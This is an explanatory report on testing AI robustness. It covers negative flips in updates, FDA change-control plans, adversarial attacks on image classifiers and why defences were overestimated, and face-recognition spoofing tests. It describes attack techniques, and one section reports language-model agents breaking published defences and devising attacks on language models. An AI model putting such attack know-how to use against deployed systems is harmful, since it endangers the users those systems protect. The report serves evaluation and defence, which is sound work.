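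Average accuracy doesn't show where the new errors fall. Suppose one hospital supplied 1,000 of the cases and the old version got 900 of them right. If the update repairs 50 errors there but creates 200, the hospital's accuracy drops from 90% to 75%. Accuracy everywhere else rises to about 94%, and overall accuracy is still 92%. The new errors may also be more serious than the ones repaired. The 500 repairs could all be false alarms that a radiologist would have dismissed in seconds, and the 300 new errors could all be missed pneumonias. New errors can do harm even if they are evenly spread, because radiologists who have learned when to trust the old version may not double-check the cases that the new one gets wrong.

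Some negative flips are almost unavoidable. Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no gain in accuracy.

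Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which adjusts for the two versions' accuracy. If the versions in the example made their errors independently, the new one would fail on 8% of the 9,000 cases the old one got right, or 720. It actually failed on 300 of them, so the relative rate is 42%.

McNemar's test checks whether an improvement could be due to chance. It leaves out the 9,200 cases on which both versions are right or both are wrong, and uses the other 800. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to be a repair as a new error. For b repairs and c new errors, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which here is (500 − 300)²/800 = 50. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 50 less than once in a hundred billion times.

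The new version is therefore almost certainly more accurate for patients like those in the test set. But McNemar's test doesn't show whether 300 new errors are acceptable. An update with 400 repairs and 400 new errors would score zero, as if nothing had changed. The provider should at least run the test separately for patients with and without pneumonia, and ask radiologists to look for a pattern in the new errors.

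### Training a model to make fewer new errors

Keeping the old version would avoid all negative flips but lose the repairs. Yan and colleagues instead train the new model to imitate the old one mainly on images the old one got right. For each training image, their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the two models' outputs. The penalty has a weight of α + β if the old model got the image right and α if it didn't.

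In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving more weight to images that the old model got right cut the flip rate only to 5.72%. Using an ensemble (a group of networks whose outputs are averaged) for each version gave the lowest flip rate, 1.70%. The ensemble also reduced the error rate to about 26%, but it had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large-scale use.

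The problem is harder when an update adds new categories, as when the X-ray provider wants the model to recognise tuberculosis as well. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained an old model on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a new one on all of them. During training, they added a fixed bonus to the new model's scores for the new categories. The scores for the old categories got no bonus, so the model had to learn those categories more firmly. The bonus was removed after training. On its own, this method made the model worse at the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues also trained it to imitate both the old model and a reference model trained on all the categories in the ordinary way.

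The negative flip rate fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, and the overall error rate barely changed (32.88% before, 32.76% after). A variant with a different measure of distance between the models reached 6.02%, but its error rate rose to 34.12%. Focal distillation reached 7.55% at best in the same test. Using the bonus requires training the extra reference model and some trial and error, since the best size of bonus differed between datasets.

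These experiments used everyday photographs, and the models were wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. An X-ray provider would have to measure the benefit on its own images and should expect some negative flips to remain.

### Three ways to define "consistent"

Whether the update in the example counts as consistent performance depends on how one fills the gap that the Act leaves.

Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. Accuracies of 90% and 92% have a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the update would pass almost any limit. But a fall from 90% to 88% has the same standard deviation, and a rise to 96% has one three times as large. A limit on variance would therefore penalise large improvements, and it wouldn't detect negative flips.

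A minimum level is more useful. If the provider declared a minimum of 89%, the new version passes, because the lower end of its confidence interval is about 91.5%. A separate minimum for each hospital would also catch the hospital that fell to 75%. But if the 300 new errors are spread evenly, every hospital improves and these minimums don't detect them.

The remaining option is to limit new errors directly. This update would fail under a maximum negative flip rate of 2% and pass under one of 5%, so the provider needs to justify its limit. One possible benchmark is the negative flip rate between two versions that differ only in their random starting values. A strict limit can also block an update that reduces total errors, and rejecting this one would leave 200 more wrong answers in every 10,000 cases.

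The best definition would probably combine a minimum accuracy for each important group with a limit on new errors of the most serious kind, such as missed pneumonias. Providers could then accept some new false alarms in return for a better model. The limit should also apply to the total change since the original version. Otherwise, three updates that each stay within a 3% limit could together cause errors in up to 9% of the cases that the original got right.

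### Changes agreed in advance

In the US, a manufacturer can agree such limits with the regulator before the first sale. Under a law passed in December 2022, FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make changes that would normally need a new application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA's current AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. As in the December 2024 edition, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact.

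In the December 2024 edition, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, using acceptance criteria the manufacturer set in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. FDA also asks about controls against malicious additions to the data and plans for returning to an earlier version. It comes closest to addressing negative flips when it asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

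One of the FDA's examples is a patient monitor whose manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. A non-inferiority test checks that the new version's sensitivity is not below the original's by more than a stated margin. For the X-ray model, suppose the margin is two percentage points and the test set contains 1,000 pneumonia cases. The new version finds 40 that the original missed, but misses 45 that the original found. Sensitivity falls by half a point, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.3 to +1.3 points. The provider can't rule out a loss of more than two points, so the update fails. With a larger test set, the interval might have been narrow enough to show whether the loss exceeds the margin.

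The EU AI Act has a similar but much less detailed mechanism. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. An X-ray model that its provider retrains once a year may not "continue to learn" in this sense, but the provider could still argue that a planned retraining is not a substantial modification under Article 3.

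Neither article prescribes the tests. A useful plan for the X-ray model would have to fix at least the following:

- **Permitted changes:** retraining on new images from the same types of patient and scanner, but no new diagnoses.
- **Data:** who may add images, how the provider screens them, and how it keeps the test set away from the developers.
- **Tests:** sensitivity and specificity by hospital, scanner and patient group, against both the original and the previous version, plus a rerun of past attacks.
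- **Limits:** a minimum for each group, the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity, and a maximum number of newly missed pneumonias.
- **After release:** a gradual rollout, results that trigger a warning or a halt, and a tested way to restore the previous version.

The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it. In the EU, a notified body would normally review the plan for an X-ray model, but the provider of a hiring system would assess its own. That provider could write a plan allowing any retraining that raises average accuracy. A similar plan for the X-ray model would have permitted the update that cut one hospital's accuracy to 75%.

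## Image classifiers: measuring accuracy under attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides public leaderboards that rank image classifiers by robust accuracy. The leaderboards use three standard collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet; CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as ships and deer; and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. None of these is medical, but the provider of the chest X-ray model could use the same method. The history of these tests also shows that robust accuracy is easy to overestimate.

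### The worst case within a limit

A digital photograph stores red, green and blue values between 0 and 255 for each pixel. On the main CIFAR leaderboards, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values from 0 to 1. The ImageNet limit is 4/255. Another CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the overall size of the change instead, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay almost the same. All these limits are meant to be small enough that the right answer doesn't change.

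An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change. For n test images xᵢ with right answers yᵢ and a classifier f, this gives:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

δ is the change to the image, with each entry between −8/255 and 8/255. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the image scores 0 if any allowed change causes a wrong answer.

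A 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, there are 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the image. Nobody can try them all, and exact mathematical methods don't scale to large networks, so testers attack the model and count the images on which the attack fails. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

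Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested one CIFAR-10 classifier with several attacks, all with the 8/255 limit.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Gradient search, 1 step | 62.4% |
| Gradient search, 20 steps | 58.7% |
| Gradient search, 100 steps | 57.0% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks | 47.3% |

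The model is the same in every row. A provider that stopped at 100 steps would have declared 57%, although the true figure is at most 47.3%. Using more test images would not have corrected this, because the sampling error with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is only about one percentage point, while the error from the weaker attack is almost ten.

A weak attack can also distort comparisons between models. Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether adding a small component that rescales signals inside a network makes the network more robust. Under the 100-step search, the component raised accuracy from 47.5% to 57.0%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, it raised accuracy from 44.3% to 47.3%, a gain about two thirds smaller.

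### How the search works

A white-box tester can calculate the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the model's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. A one-step attack moves every pixel value as far as the limit allows, in whichever direction raises the loss. The usual stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

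xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + η × sign(∇L(xₖ)))

L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. "Clip" pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified two common reasons why this search fails. One is a fixed step size, because the search needs large steps to explore and small ones to refine. The other is the standard loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. If the model is extremely confident in that answer, p is almost 1 and the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 could therefore stop the attack from working without changing any of the network's decisions.

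One published CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A search for adversarial inputs using the standard loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while a search using a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores reduced it to 41.2%.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses as its standard test:

1. A gradient search with the standard loss and an automatically adjusted step size.
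2. A similar search with the scale-free loss, aimed at particular wrong categories.
3. A search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
4. A black-box search that tries random changes and submits up to 5,000 queries per image.

RobustBench runs the attacks in AutoAttack in sequence, each only on the images the model still classifies correctly. The attacks need to vary because a model can resist one and fail completely against the next, as with one CIFAR-10 model that kept 89.5% accuracy under the first attack but 0% under the second. AutoAttack also has no settings to tune, so a provider can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

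RobustBench excludes models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably on these models. If the X-ray system contains a component with any of these properties, the provider needs an attack designed for it.

### Why defences looked stronger than they were

Suppose the X-ray provider adds a filter that rounds pixel values coarsely, hoping to erase small malicious changes. Most tiny changes to the input now have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker's search stalls. Robust accuracy looks high even though many harmful changes still exist. Researchers call this a masked gradient. An attacker can often get around it by ignoring the filter when calculating the direction of each step and checking the result on the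 complete system.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, like the filter. Others used randomness, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. The rest involved such long calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew far too large. They designed a way around each problem, fully circumventing six of the seven defences, which reduced their accuracy to 9% or lower, and partly circumventing the seventh.

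Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

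Developers called many of these tests adaptive when they were not. Some had reused an attack designed for somebody else's defence. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that did not reliably indicate an error, so even a perfect search could end with an image that the model classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. A test report should therefore explain which parts of the defence might block the search and what the tester did about each one.

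Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The ranking of models also changed. One model fell from a published 66.9% to 26.9%, while another fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, so a buyer choosing between them on the published figures would have chosen the weaker one.

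Defences that use randomness need extra care when tested. Croce and Hein tested nine such cases separately, averaging 20 gradient calculations for most steps of the attack. Accuracy under attack was lower than published in all nine cases, and in one it fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Testers can also submit each altered image too few times when a defence is random. Suppose such a defence misclassifies a certain altered X-ray 30% of the time. A tester who submits it once will probably record a correct answer, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, because 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

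This problem has persisted. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews recent work on diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to try to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests used single random runs and flawed gradients. Kassis and co-authors corrected both in 2025, and the defence's measured robustness fell sharply, even when the system took a majority vote over several runs.

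### Signs of an unsound evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. These results are the first five rows below, and the other three rows follow from the later re-evaluations.

| In the test report | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | The longer search is getting stuck |
| A black-box attack works better than a white-box one | The gradient is misleading, since a white-box attacker could also use the black-box method |
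| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | The gradient search is missing nearby errors |
| A much larger limit barely lowers accuracy | The search has stalled |
| Some images survive with no limit at all | The attack is faulty, since it could have replaced the whole image |
| There is only one type of attack | Another type might succeed easily |
| The defence is random but the tester used one draw | The result depends on luck |
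| The attack comes from a test of a different defence | Nobody has tried to exploit this defence's own weaknesses |

One of the 13 defences deliberately used a function that disrupts gradients. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The black-box part of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box parts had finished, which is the warning sign in the second row. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran the black-box search from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now displays a warning whenever its black-box part lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

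A report with none of these signs can still be wrong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise researchers for treating the five original signs as a conclusive test, because some masked gradients show none of them. The checklist is therefore better for rejecting a test report than for approving one.

### Adversarial training and its cost

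The defence that held up best in 2018 was adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer runs a short gradient search for harmful changes, then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. In mathematical terms, the developer chooses the network's parameters θ to solve:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best change, and the outer minimum is the developer's response. Without adversarial training, a model has almost no resistance to AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, found that the attack pushed nearly all such models below 10% accuracy.

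Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for 186 RobustBench models by comparing them with ordinary models. The table gives averages, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
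| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, overall size limit | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs. The estimate is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related network design instead of the same one. For the CIFAR-10 models with an exact match, the average gap at 8/255 is 7.9 points.

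The strongest CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. In early 2021, the top robust accuracy was 66.6%. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so a stronger one may exist elsewhere. The best CIFAR-10 result that Gonçalves and colleagues report in 2026 is 51.6%, but their aim was to improve much smaller networks.

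On 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model makes about 50 errors (99.5% accuracy) and the most robust model makes about 640. Even if the ordinary model failed on every attacked image, the robust model would make fewer errors overall only when attackers altered more than about 7% of all images. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks. The argument for the robust X-ray model would have to depend on how much harm a deliberate error can do, or on the risk that one successful method spreads to many hospitals.

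Robust models have other drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the confidence of robust models differed from their actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were underconfident, so an X-ray system that refers uncertain cases to a radiologist might refer far too many, although the developer can correct much of this by rescaling the scores. Robust accuracy also varied widely between categories, so the provider should report it separately for patients with and without pneumonia.

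### More than one type of change

A model trained against small changes in pixel values may have little resistance to other alterations. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks per model. Some types limited the change in pixel values in different ways, while others shifted colours, moved pixels slightly or altered the image through JPEG compression.

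Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues scored each model relative to what seems achievable. They divided its accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained specifically against that attack, then multiplied by 100. The best average score across all attacks was 67.76, but no model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. If the specially trained network reached 60% accuracy, a score of 3.30 would mean about 2% accuracy. Every model did worse than random guessing on its worst attack.

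Attacks that moved pixels were generally the hardest to resist. Further training sometimes made the problem worse. In one experiment, it raised the average score but lowered the worst score.

None of the 16 models had been trained against all nine types, so these results mostly show how models perform against unfamiliar attacks. Real attackers can use unfamiliar attacks too, which is a reason to test more widely and not to average the results. Suppose the X-ray model has a robust accuracy of 75% against faint pixel changes and 60% against slight warping. The average is 67.5%, but an attacker who can choose the better method for each image reduces accuracy to 60% or lower. If the two attacks succeed on entirely different images, accuracy falls to 35%. The provider should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the threat model.

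### Faint changes and real attackers

Critics object that hardly any real attacker would make thousands of tiny, precisely calculated pixel changes. The people behind the altered phishing pages, for example, did not. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier misread it in most video frames from a moving car. Stickers change the pixels in a small area by far more than the 8/255 limit allows, so a good score on RobustBench is little evidence of resistance to them.

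A second objection is that AutoAttack's changes are too easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple software could detect AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost perfectly. It also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, which matters for X-rays because they are much larger than CIFAR images.

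The detection result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection. Tramèr and colleagues got past several defences that detect altered images, often by making the network's internal signals resemble those for a natural image of another category. If the X-ray provider adds a detector, the detector becomes part of the system, so the tester must attack it and the classifier together.

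The first objection is harder to answer. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept that resistance to small changes is necessary, but that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They also found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on blurred or noisy images and on photographs from other sources. But this was a correlation among existing models, so it can't replace a test on images from a new scanner.

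For the X-ray model, whether faint changes are a realistic attack depends on who can access the images. A hospital insider who can edit image files can make these changes directly, without stickers or a camera. They could also replace the file with another patient's X-ray, which even a robust classifier wouldn't detect. A faint change is mainly useful to an attacker who expects a radiologist to look at the image too. The provider should keep the faint-change test as a minimum because it requires few resources and allows comparison with other models. It should add tests for cropping, blurring, warping or physical alterations wherever the threat model makes them plausible.

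### Automating the attacker

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language models the code of 51 defences from published research and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The agent could write and run programs, and it succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

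In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 research defences. In the final version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model in the final version's summary, broke 30% of the defences and 79% of the exercises. It dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Agents can also invent methods. In *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), an agent devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

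Carlini and colleagues' best agent failed to get 20 of the 51 research defences running in a form it could attack, and it couldn't obtain a usable gradient for another nine. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it could run a gradient attack, and they provide almost no evidence of how strong the defences were. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow.

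A provider can remove many of these obstacles by giving the agent clean, documented code and a working version of the model. Cost is no longer a strong reason to skip the test, since Carlini and colleagues spent between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. If the agent finds harmful changes, anyone can verify them by running the altered images through the classifier. If it finds none, the provider should check the agent's logs to see whether it ever ran a working attack.

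## Face recognition: tests supervised by laboratories and authorities

In the tests described so far, the provider or a research team chose the attacks. For face recognition, independent laboratories have tested commercial products against masks and photographs for years, using published methods. This testing is the best-established example of supervised evaluation, in which someone other than the developer runs or oversees the test.

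Most of these products verify identity. Someone opening a bank account on their phone photographs their passport and takes a selfie, and the software decides whether the two faces match. An impostor might hold a photograph of the real customer up to the camera, play a video of them or wear a mask. These are called presentation attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images, such as a deepfake video, into the software.

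### How a laboratory tests for masks and photographs

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks. It covers only attacks at the camera, not the security of the whole system. It specifies how laboratories should test and what they should report, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, adds pass marks and a detailed procedure in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

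The laboratory first chooses attack types. A type (the standard calls it a "species") is a set of fakes made in the same way, such as paper masks, that differ only in whose face they show. FIDO requires 14 types, six at level A and eight at level B. A layman could prepare a level A attack within a day, for example by showing a photo from social media on a phone. A level B attack, such as a paper mask or a video of a face that moves and blinks, takes some skill and up to a week to prepare. At least four of the level B types must target the technology in the product under test.

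Next, the laboratory enrols 15 volunteers and makes one fake of each type for each volunteer, 210 fakes in all. It also checks that the fakes are good enough, for instance by showing that they fool a face recognition system that has no attack detection. Otherwise, the product would get credit for rejecting a badly printed mask.

A tester then makes ten attempts with each fake, varying the presentation slightly. That gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 overall. An attempt ends when the product accepts or rejects the face. If the product can't process the image, the attack counts as stopped.

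The laboratory also has to measure how often the product turns away real customers, since a product that rejected everyone would stop every attack. At least 25 volunteers, or 100 at FIDO's higher level for identity checks, each verify themselves ten times with changes in lighting, pose and expression. The vendor sets the product's decision threshold before testing and has to keep it for both parts, so it can't use a strict setting against the masks and a lenient one for the volunteers.

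ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a separate error rate for each part:

attack error rate for one type = attacks of that type classified as genuine / all attacks of that type

genuine-user error rate = genuine attempts classified as attacks / all genuine attempts

These appear in test reports as APCER and BPCER. FIDO's own figures describe the complete product, so an attack counts as successful only if the product both misses the fake and matches the face to the victim. A poor likeness might get past the attack detection and still fail to match, so a FIDO rate can be lower than the APCER for the same product.

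The attack rate has to be given separately for each type of fake, because a product that stops every fake of 13 types but accepts every fake of a 14th has an average rate of only about 7%.

### The thresholds in force

FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, as the active one. It sets these limits:

| Product | Attacks accepted, per type | Attacks accepted, all types | Genuine users refused |
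|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification for remote identity checks | 7% | 4% | 7%, or 5% at level 2 if the reference photo is a digital file from the document |
| Biometric login, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | No limit | 7% (level 2) or 5% (level 2+) |
| Biometric login, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | No limit | 7% (level 1) or 5% (level 1+) |

For an identity check, the product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attack attempts of any one type and 84 of all 2,100. For genuine users, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the share refused to be below the limit, but for attacks the laboratory only compares the count with the limit. A product that accepts 10 of 150 masks therefore passes with a measured rate of 6.7%, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

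FIDO answers that vendors aim well below the limits to avoid failing by bad luck. At least one vendor, iProov, did much better than required. Its certificate (FIDO Alliance, 2024) lists an attack acceptance rate of 0.00% and a refusal rate for genuine users of 0.14%. The laboratory evaluation dates from June 2024, and the certificate expires in January 2028.

### No acceptances in 150 attempts

Suppose a product accepts none of 150 attempts with paper masks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its acceptance rate for paper masks is 3/150, or 2%. The result gives no bound for silicone masks if the laboratory didn't test any.

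Even the 2% bound is too low, because the rule assumes independent attempts. These 150 consist of ten attempts with each of 15 masks, and a product that rejects a mask once will probably reject it again. If all ten attempts with a mask always gave the same result, the test would amount to 15 trials, and the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. The right bound is between 2% and 18%, depending on how much the results vary between attempts with the same mask.

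A product that stops all 2,100 attacks has an overall bound of about 0.14%, which applies to an attacker who picks one of the 14 types at random. If the attacker picks the best type, the bound for a single type still applies.

Attackers can also try more than once. FIDO limits identity checks to five tries. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would have a 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, chance of getting through. At 6.7% per try, a rate that just passes, that chance would be 29%.

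### Video that never passes through the camera

Under FIDO's requirements, the vendor documents its protections against injection attacks and the laboratory checks the documentation. Nobody has to attempt an injection, so a product could pass the whole test and still accept a deepfake that an attacker feeds in by bypassing the camera.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), covers this gap. It distinguishes the method of getting false data into the system, such as a fake webcam, from the false data itself, such as a deepfake, which it calls the instrument. Each combination of method and instrument is a separate attack type. Defences can work on either part, by detecting the fake camera or the fake face. A product that relies entirely on detecting fake cameras has no defence if an attacker finds another way to inject the data.

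The specification relies more on deliberately searching for failures, and less on counting, than the presentation tests do. The laboratory looks for weaknesses it can exploit, then rates each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and access it needed. Whether the product passes depends on these ratings.

The specification also limits how many genuine users a product may refuse. According to iProov (2026), the limit is 15%, and the company's own product refused 1.3%. This limit is generous, since a product that refused one genuine user in seven would pass.

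CEN approved the text in October 2024 for an initial three years, and its members were due to comment after two years on whether to turn it into a full European standard. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports that a draft set three levels of attack, in line with the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It also describes a French government scheme for remote identity checks that already requires penetration testing with injection attacks. The planned international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2025, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*.

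Testers now seem more worried about injection attacks than about masks. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, a representative of the test laboratory Ingenium calls the detection of presentation attacks "fairly mature". Ingenium sells injection tests, so it has an interest in saying this. The government comparisons below are less reassuring about masks and photographs.

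### What government comparisons found

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) compared 82 algorithms from 45 developers. NIST ran each one on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine images, which it kept on its own computers. The attacks were of nine publicly known types, but NIST didn't tell the developers which ones it had chosen.

The table shows results for impersonation using still images. The third column uses thresholds at which each algorithm wrongly flags 1% of genuine images, and the fourth uses thresholds at which each misses 1% of attacks. Each figure comes from whichever algorithm did best on that measure, so no single product achieved them all.

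| Attack type | Attack images | Lowest share of attacks missed | Lowest share of genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0.0% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

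Some attack types are much harder to detect than others. To catch 99% of the type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm had to wrongly flag one in five genuine images. The undisclosed types look harder partly because NIST revealed only the types that several developers could already detect well. Ranking attacks by how hard they are to make can mislead. FIDO places silicone masks at level C, above anything its laboratories have to test, yet several algorithms detected them easily.

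Zooming in raised every algorithm's error rate, in some cases by a lot. Some of the algorithms were probably detecting the edge of the tablet or the hands holding it more than the fake face. Averaging the scores of four of the better algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation.

These tests used stored images and software that analyses only the picture. Many commercial products also ask the user to turn their head, or flash coloured light at the face, so they might do better. The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested both kinds of product with human participants. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the latest round included six active systems, which require the user to do something, and 12 passive ones. Three active systems and one passive system met or beat the threshold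 for attacks. The passive one missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% allowed.

Results varied even more in the department's previous round. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four systems stopped every attack, while one missed 88% of the screens and printouts. Results also differed significantly by type of smartphone, so a result from one phone may not hold for another.

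### Where the AI Act draws the line

Annex III of the AI Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk. Such a system recognises people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is a camera that checks everyone entering a railway station against a watchlist. The same entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. This exclusion covers the bank's selfie check and most of the products with the certificates described above. For Article 15, these certificates are therefore useful mainly as an example of how to test.

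A provider of the watchlist system couldn't reuse these tests, because people on a watchlist want to avoid recognition, while an impostor at the bank wants to be recognised as a particular person. Ngan and colleagues tested evasion separately, on only 27 of the 82 algorithms. On the type 4 images, the best algorithm for detecting evasion missed 62% of attacks when it was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images, compared with 13% for impersonation. The people in these images also faced the camera and cooperated, which few people do when walking through a station.

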